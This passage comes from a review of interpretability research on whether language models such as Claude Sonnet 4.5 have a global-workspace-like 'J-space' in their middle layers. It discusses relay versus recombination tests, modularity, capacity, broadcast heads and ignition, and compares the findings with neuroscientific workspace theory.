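The information that decided this behaviour was therefore outside the J-space. If Gurnee and colleagues described the task as automatic, they would be explaining the result after the fact. The result also depended on how the researchers divided the state. When they split it using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break states into simpler parts, swapping either part reduced acceptance substantially, to 12% for one and 7% for the other.

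*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the model Minerva-7B, concludes that the J-lens is more useful for reading states than for intervening on them. When used for reading the middle band, the J-lens identified 25 prompts on which the model was suppressing something, compared with 21 for the logit lens, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125).

### Passing on an answer or working it out

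When a model needs its middle region to answer a question, the region may hold an intermediate result that later layers use in a further step, or a finished answer that they pass on. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, call the first case recombination and the second relay. Deleting the information ruins the answer in both cases, so researchers can't use ablation to distinguish them.

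Their test copies a message from one input into another, chosen so that each possibility leads to a different answer. In the first input, the football is with Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, the football is with Bill, who is now in the kitchen. One part of the network knows who has each object, and another knows where each person is. Both inputs ask where the football is. The researchers take the message that the first part sends on the second input and insert it into the first:

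| What the receiving part does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Relays a finished answer | Kitchen |
| Uses "Bill" to look up a location in its own memory | Hospital |

He and Wu first checked the test on small networks built either to relay or to recombine, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to a language model with 6.9 million parameters, whose parts can communicate only through a shared workspace. The copied message produced the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. The message worked by changing what the receiving part looked up. When they restored the original lookup and left the new message in place, the original answer returned in all but one of 2,048 cases.

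Models with the same design can process information differently. Two models that differed only in their training data both failed without the workspace and responded the same way to an ordinary patch, but one was relaying answers while the other was recombining information. A third kind of model, built with a workspace, hardly used it.

Ablation can also miss information that a model uses. In two models with a second route between their parts, switching off the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. Yet copied messages changed 76 and 134 answers to the one predicted by recombination, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. Claude may therefore have been using the J-space even for tasks it could still do after J-space ablation. The swaps in the Spanish passages are better evidence, because they replaced the information with something misleading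 instead of removing it.

He and Wu tested one pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a task that required generating a name and later looking it up in a table of codes. Copying the name's representation raised the number of answers predicted by recombination from 12 to 71 out of 128. They chose a place in the model where they already knew what information passed through. They did not test the J-space, which they describe as a natural next target, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the claim about Claude's middle region.

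The two-step swaps by Gurnee and colleagues come close to this test. They built the representation of "China" from prompts that asked different questions about it, which should have averaged out the finished answer to any one question. They counted a swap as successful if the model answered the original question for the new country, as recombination predicts. But they checked only for that answer and didn't identify which later components used the country to find it.

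A direct test could copy the J-space part of the model's state from one question into another. The first question could be about the language of the country that built the Great Wall, and the second about the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the model still answered "Paris" to the second question, the copied part would have had no effect on the answer. "Chinese" would mean that the J-space had carried a finished answer, and "Beijing" that later layers had taken the country from the J-space and computed its capital. Restoring the original attention patterns in those layers would then show whether the capital came from states elsewhere in the prompt or from the layers' own weights.

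## Whether the regions form modules around a shared workspace

The concepts that the J-lens finds in Claude's middle layers affect its answers, but a store of useful concepts is only one part of a global workspace. Global workspace theory also describes how the rest of the system is organised and how information enters and leaves the store.

### What the theory requires

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors for tasks such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. A shared store of limited capacity, called the workspace, holds a selected piece of information and makes it available to all of them. The processors can then work together on an unfamiliar task, and the person can report the information and reason about it.

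Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed the neuronal version of the theory. In their account, neurons with long connections, which are densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex, amplify the selected information and share it across the brain. When a stimulus is strong enough to reach awareness, it causes ignition, in which activity suddenly grows and spreads after about 250 milliseconds, then sustains itself. A weaker stimulus activates only specialised circuits, and the activity soon dies away. A stimulus at the threshold causes ignition on some trials but not on others. Dehaene and Naccache also describe the workspace as a bottleneck, which is why people concentrating on one thing can miss a person in a gorilla suit.

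The theory therefore requires separate processors, limited capacity, broadcast to all the processors, and abrupt entry. Butlin and colleagues use a similar list, but in place of abrupt entry they require that the workspace's current contents influence what enters next. They also distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Privileged set.** Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
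- **Privileged stream.** These representations form a unified whole, for example because they share mechanisms for entry and for affecting other processes.
- **Workspace.** The stream connects specialised modules in the way the theory describes.

They find strong support for a privileged set of representations, but they aren't convinced that there is a stream. For example, some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two groups might have little influence on each other. The J-lens could still find both, since both make certain words more likely.

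### Modules

A module is encapsulated if it works only from its own inputs and passes on only its results. Human vision seems to be partly encapsulated. In a well-known illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equally long lines make the lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them.

A block of similar layers is weak evidence of encapsulation, because every layer can read the whole residual stream. Layers also run one after another, whereas the processors in global workspace theory work in parallel on different kinds of information. The early, middle and late regions are more like stages that all information passes through.

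A three-block map could also arise in a model with no modules. If every circuit gradually changed its information from a form suited to the input into a form suited to the output, layers at similar depths would resemble one another even if all the circuits were thoroughly entangled. Conversely, a model could have well-isolated modules for grammar and arithmetic in the same layers, and a map that treats each layer as one unit would not show them.

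In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown encapsulated modules. Dehaene and Naccache make a stronger claim in their commentary, that a separation between such modules and a workspace "appears with training". The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that some processing depends on the J-space and some doesn't. A model that can still judge grammar after J-space ablation must do so without the J-space, but the circuits it uses could be heavily interconnected rather than divided into modules.

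Butlin and colleagues suggest that language models may consist of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they connect to one another. This affects what broadcast means. In the classical theory, even a computation that doesn't use the workspace directly belongs to a module that receives the workspace's contents. Without modules, many circuits might have no connection to the workspace. They still accept the term "global workspace" for Anthropic's findings, partly because the classical picture may be idealised even for the brain.

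To test for encapsulation, researchers could pick a group of attention heads and neurons that seems to make verbs agree with their subjects, and specify whether the subject is singular or plural as the only information it should need. They would then keep that information fixed and replace everything else the group receives with values from unrelated prompts. A 2% change in the group's output would suggest encapsulation, while a 40% change would count against it. They could also change the group's output while holding the J-space fixed. If distant circuits still responded, the group would have a route to them that bypasses the workspace.

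### A shared format across layers

Regions could also be separate because each encodes information in its own way. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on single MLP neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, as their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), explains. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

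This counts against the idea that each region has a private code, because a vector moved into a region with a different code should lose its meaning. The layers where meaning does change would support the boundaries in the J-lens map if they cluster near 38% or 92% of depth, but not if they are scattered or occur only at the very ends of the model.

The result and the representational drift that Belrose and colleagues measured can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose one direction always encodes grammar and a perpendicular one always encodes topic. In an early layer, their variances are 4 and 1, and in a later layer they are 1 and 4. The cosine similarity between the two layers' covariance patterns is (4 × 1 + 1 × 4)/(4² + 1²) ≈ 0.47, although each direction still encodes the same thing. A boundary between layers found with such a statistic can therefore reflect a change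 in what the model represents rather than in how it represents it.

Shone and Dunlap also describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the question of who wrote the last of the four Gospels. A model with strictly separate modules for computing and religion would not share a neuron between them. This is only one neuron, but they also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge spread out like this could still belong to a module, but the module would be a scattered set of neurons rather than a block of layers.

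Two modules could use the same format and still be isolated, if neither reads the other's output. Nanda gives a reason to expect a shared format even without modules. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves both "basketball" and "Chicago" before later text determines which is relevant. Many circuits can produce "basketball" and many others can use it, so it is efficient for all of them to use the same direction. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one other reads doesn't need a widely shared direction, so it may stay outside the shared format.

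### Capacity

To estimate how much the J-space holds, Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state with a growing number of J-lens vectors and compared the result with an approximation from random vectors. They stopped counting when adding a J-lens vector improved the approximation less than adding a random one. For example, if the tenth J-lens vector explains another 0.4% of the variance and the tenth random vector explains another 0.1%, the tenth counts. If the J-lens vector adds less than the random one by the twenty-sixth, the count is about 25.

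In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the count was near zero in the first third of the layers and had a median of about 25 in the middle band. At that count, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more variance than the random vectors did. A small share alone doesn't show a bottleneck, because 25 directions are few compared with the thousands of dimensions in a state. If a state's variance were spread evenly over 5,000 dimensions, any 25 perpendicular directions would hold only 0.5% of it.

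Dehaene and Naccache suggest that 25 is too high as a count of ideas, since several tokens may describe one object or scene. They compare it with the three or four items that most estimates give for human working memory. Butlin and colleagues point out that the count may also be too low, because the J-lens misses concepts that have no single token, possibly including "sheepdog".

A better test of capacity is to give the model a longer list and count how many items are represented at once. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if it reached the J-lens's top 25 at any layer of the middle band. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present, however long the list became, and only one or two were present at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all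 80 were present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category rather than remembering each word.

The top-25 rule could create part of the limit. After the single word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". If every word brought in four associates, five words would fill all 25 places at a layer. However, the main pattern was similar with other cut-offs, so the rule is unlikely to explain the whole limit.

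New material also displaced old material. When a list switched from animals to colours, colour words dominated the readout after just one colour. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category disappeared within a few words of the switch. Individual words had stayed in the readout long after the model read them, so time alone didn't remove the old categories.

This looks like competition for limited space, but it could also be a change in which words the model is likely to produce later. The J-lens finds words that the model may produce later, and animals become less likely once the list has moved on to colours. The second explanation also accounts for the animals that appeared before the model had read them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling the model beforehand that it must name the animals at the end. If the animals still vanished when the colours began,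 that would be much better evidence of a capacity limit.

In another test, the model could represent two concepts at the same token position, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while also representing a separate concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss of performance as moderate. The limit may therefore depend more on how much processing a task needs than on the number of concepts.

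### Broadcast

Swapping one country for another in the J-space can change the model's answers about its capital, language and currency, so many operations can use the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of broadcast in the model's weights. They measured how strongly the next layer's MLP responds to a direction v of length 1:

gain(v) = ‖MLPₗ₊₁(v)‖ / median of ‖MLPₗ₊₁(u)‖ over random directions u

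The gain of J-lens vectors was near 1 before the middle band, rose to roughly 10 within it, and fell in the last layers. The gain of individual neurons' output vectors stayed near 1 throughout. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' outputs keep a stable meaning across layers, so a stable meaning is not enough for a signal to be strongly amplified.

Gain doesn't measure how many parts of the MLP respond. One neuron that adds a vector of length 10 produces the same gain as 100 neurons that each add a vector of length 1 in perpendicular directions, since √100 = 10. Only the second case resembles broadcast. A separate analysis of the weights supports the second case, because it found that directions aligned with the J-space connect to neurons more broadly as well as more strongly. The gain measurement is also approximate because it feeds v to the MLP without the rest of the state.

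The selection objection applies here too, because directions chosen for their large effects on the output should have a higher gain than random ones.

To measure broadcast between token positions, Gurnee and colleagues scored each attention head on how strongly it transmits J-lens vectors and how faithfully it copies them. A faithful head turns the vector for "France" into one that is closer to the original than to any other token's vector. The fidelity score averages the reciprocal of the correct token's rank, so ranks of first, second and fourth for three vectors give (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 ≈ 0.58. They then subtracted the score for random directions to remove the advantage of heads that copy everything.

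They called the top 1% of heads in the middle band broadcast heads. They chose the best heads in the same way for several other sets of directions, including the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which keeps their arrangement relative to one another. The heads chosen for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures. This is good evidence of specialisation, because each set was tested with its own best heads.

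The researchers then switched off the broadcast heads, or an equal number of random heads in the same layers:

| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that remain, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the top next-token prediction changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads on) | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |

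In the last test, the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector while the model processed the user's message, then asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. Switching off the broadcast heads greatly reduced reports of one but changed ordinary predictions little, which suggests that these heads carry information needed for reporting. Random heads are a lenient control, though, because the researchers had chosen the broadcast heads partly for their strong outputs. A stricter control would switch off equally strong heads that carry other content.

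Butlin and colleagues consider these heads the kind of evidence that would support a unified stream, but find it inconclusive. The scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space or copy it imperfectly. Heads that carried most of the J-space accurately would convince them more.

Information in a workspace should also stay available for a while. In Elie's informal study of open models, the influence of a change to the middle band on later tokens kept fading out to about 1,500 tokens in the two models tested on long passages. The influence of early layers faded more slowly. This is mild evidence against the middle layers being a special long-term store. However, the measurements average over ordinary text, in which the model may rarely need to hold a particular concept for long.

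Broadcast within a transformer also goes only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 40's output can reach layer 41 and above, at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. It can't reach layer 20 at any position unless the model first produces a token that carries the information. The early layers, which the map labels "sensory", therefore can't receive what the middle layers broadcast during the same pass. In the brain, by contrast, ignition amplifies activity in the circuits that first extracted the information.

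### Entry

The task partly determines what enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first in the J-lens readout at several layers. Across many trials, the chosen concept almost never appeared without an instruction, often appeared when they told the model to think about it, and sometimes appeared when they told the model to ignore it.

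The task also affects which concepts enter the J-space when the prompt doesn't name one. The model read the same unfinished passage after each of two questions. When asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the readouts. When asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. The model used the grammatical information both times, but the label entered the J-space only when the model had to report it.

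These experiments show that the J-space is selective, but not that concepts enter it abruptly. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had demonstrated this abrupt entry, called ignition, in the model. They proposed showing the model a stimulus at increasing strengths, such as an image at increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, earlier activity outside the J-space should grow steadily, while the J-space should switch on at a threshold. Repeated trials at that threshold should split into those where the J-space switches on and those where it doesn't. They also asked whether holding one concept in the J-space makes it harder for another to enter.

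Anthropic added two experiments in response, the ambiguous-input test with blended countries and the test that combined arithmetic with a second concept. The blended-country test showed a sharp switch and two groups of outcomes, but it varied which country the input favoured, not the input's strength. A model that always settles on one of two countries could still represent a very weak input weakly. The contrast experiment would test this directly. Dehaene and Naccache still list ignition among the features that researchers have yet to demonstrate fully.

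Rahbar's Ignition Index measures a different kind of abruptness. Rahbar trained classifiers at every layer to recover information such as whether a sentence was grammatical, then fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy:

accuracy at layer l = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(l − l₀)))

Here l₀ is the midpoint of the rise and β is its steepness. The corresponding curve in the brain experiments plots response against stimulus strength, whereas Rahbar's plots accuracy against depth. A steep rise in Rahbar's curve therefore means only that information becomes easy to decode within a few layers, which can happen regardless of how the model responds to weak inputs.

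The study compared ordinary transformers with Huginn, which repeats a block of layers, and Mamba, which has no attention and carries a running summary from one token to the next:

| Models | Average β, all fits | Average β, excluding fits at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary transformers | 130.0 | 77.2 |
| Huginn, across depth | 111.0 | 56.8 |
| Two Mamba models | 68.7 | 36.4 |

Rahbar interprets the gap between transformers and Mamba as a sign that attention provides global broadcast. When the task labels were shuffled, the average steepness fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so it isn't just an artifact of the classifiers. But 23% of the fits reached the cap of 300, mostly where the input was so corrupted that accuracy was close to chance.

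According to the paper's formula, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/β layers, which is 0.03 layers at the transformers' average β and 0.06 at Mamba's. Measurements taken once per layer can't distinguish two changes that both finish between one layer and the next, so the averages depend heavily on values of β that the data can't determine. The plotted curves are more informative, and those for the larger Mamba model are nearly straight.

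Three of Rahbar's four preregistered hypotheses were not confirmed as predicted. Rahbar predicted that Huginn would have the steepest curves because it reuses its layers, but its curves were less steep than those of the ordinary transformers. They were much steeper when measured across repetitions instead (β = 234.8), but Rahbar adopted that measure only after the original prediction failed.

Rahbar corrupted the inputs to six different degrees, so the same data could test something closer to ignition. Fitting the curve across input strengths at each layer, instead of across layers at each strength, would show whether the response develops a threshold in the middle layers. The test would also need the classifiers' outputs for each input, because average accuracy can't show whether individual trials split into two groups.

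### Differences from brains

Dehaene and Naccache identify the lack of recurrence in transformers as a key difference from the brain, where loops between regions keep information active after the stimulus has gone. A transformer's forward pass runs from the first layer to the last and stops, so it can't sustain activity by itself. It also has nothing like the spontaneous activity of a resting brain, which changes during sleep and anaesthesia.

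They give two reasons why the difference may matter less than it seems. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in mental arithmetic, so depth can partly replace time. The model also takes its own output as input, which creates a loop across tokens. But the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one pass, and the loop passes on only the chosen token, though attention can still retrieve earlier states.

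The two workspaces also differ physically. The neuronal theory predicts neurons specialised for the workspace, while the J-space is a set of directions in the same vectors that carry everything else. Dehaene and Naccache note that nobody yet knows whether the brain also uses such overlapping patterns. They add that attention gives a model direct access to all the earlier text, and that a model has no body and forms no lasting memories of its conversations.

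Nanda accepts that models have a working memory but is not convinced by every detail of the structural evidence. Some of that evidence may have other explanations or may not apply to other models. He takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace. A working memory with a common format would explain much of the evidence on broadcast without requiring encapsulated modules or ignition.

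A map of layers can't settle whether a model has experiences, because researchers disagree about what experience requires. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. Butlin and colleagues see the findings as evidence that information is available for reasoning and report, but remain highly uncertain about whether there is anything it is like to be the model. Dehaene and Naccache expect that question to disappear once scientists can explain how such access works.
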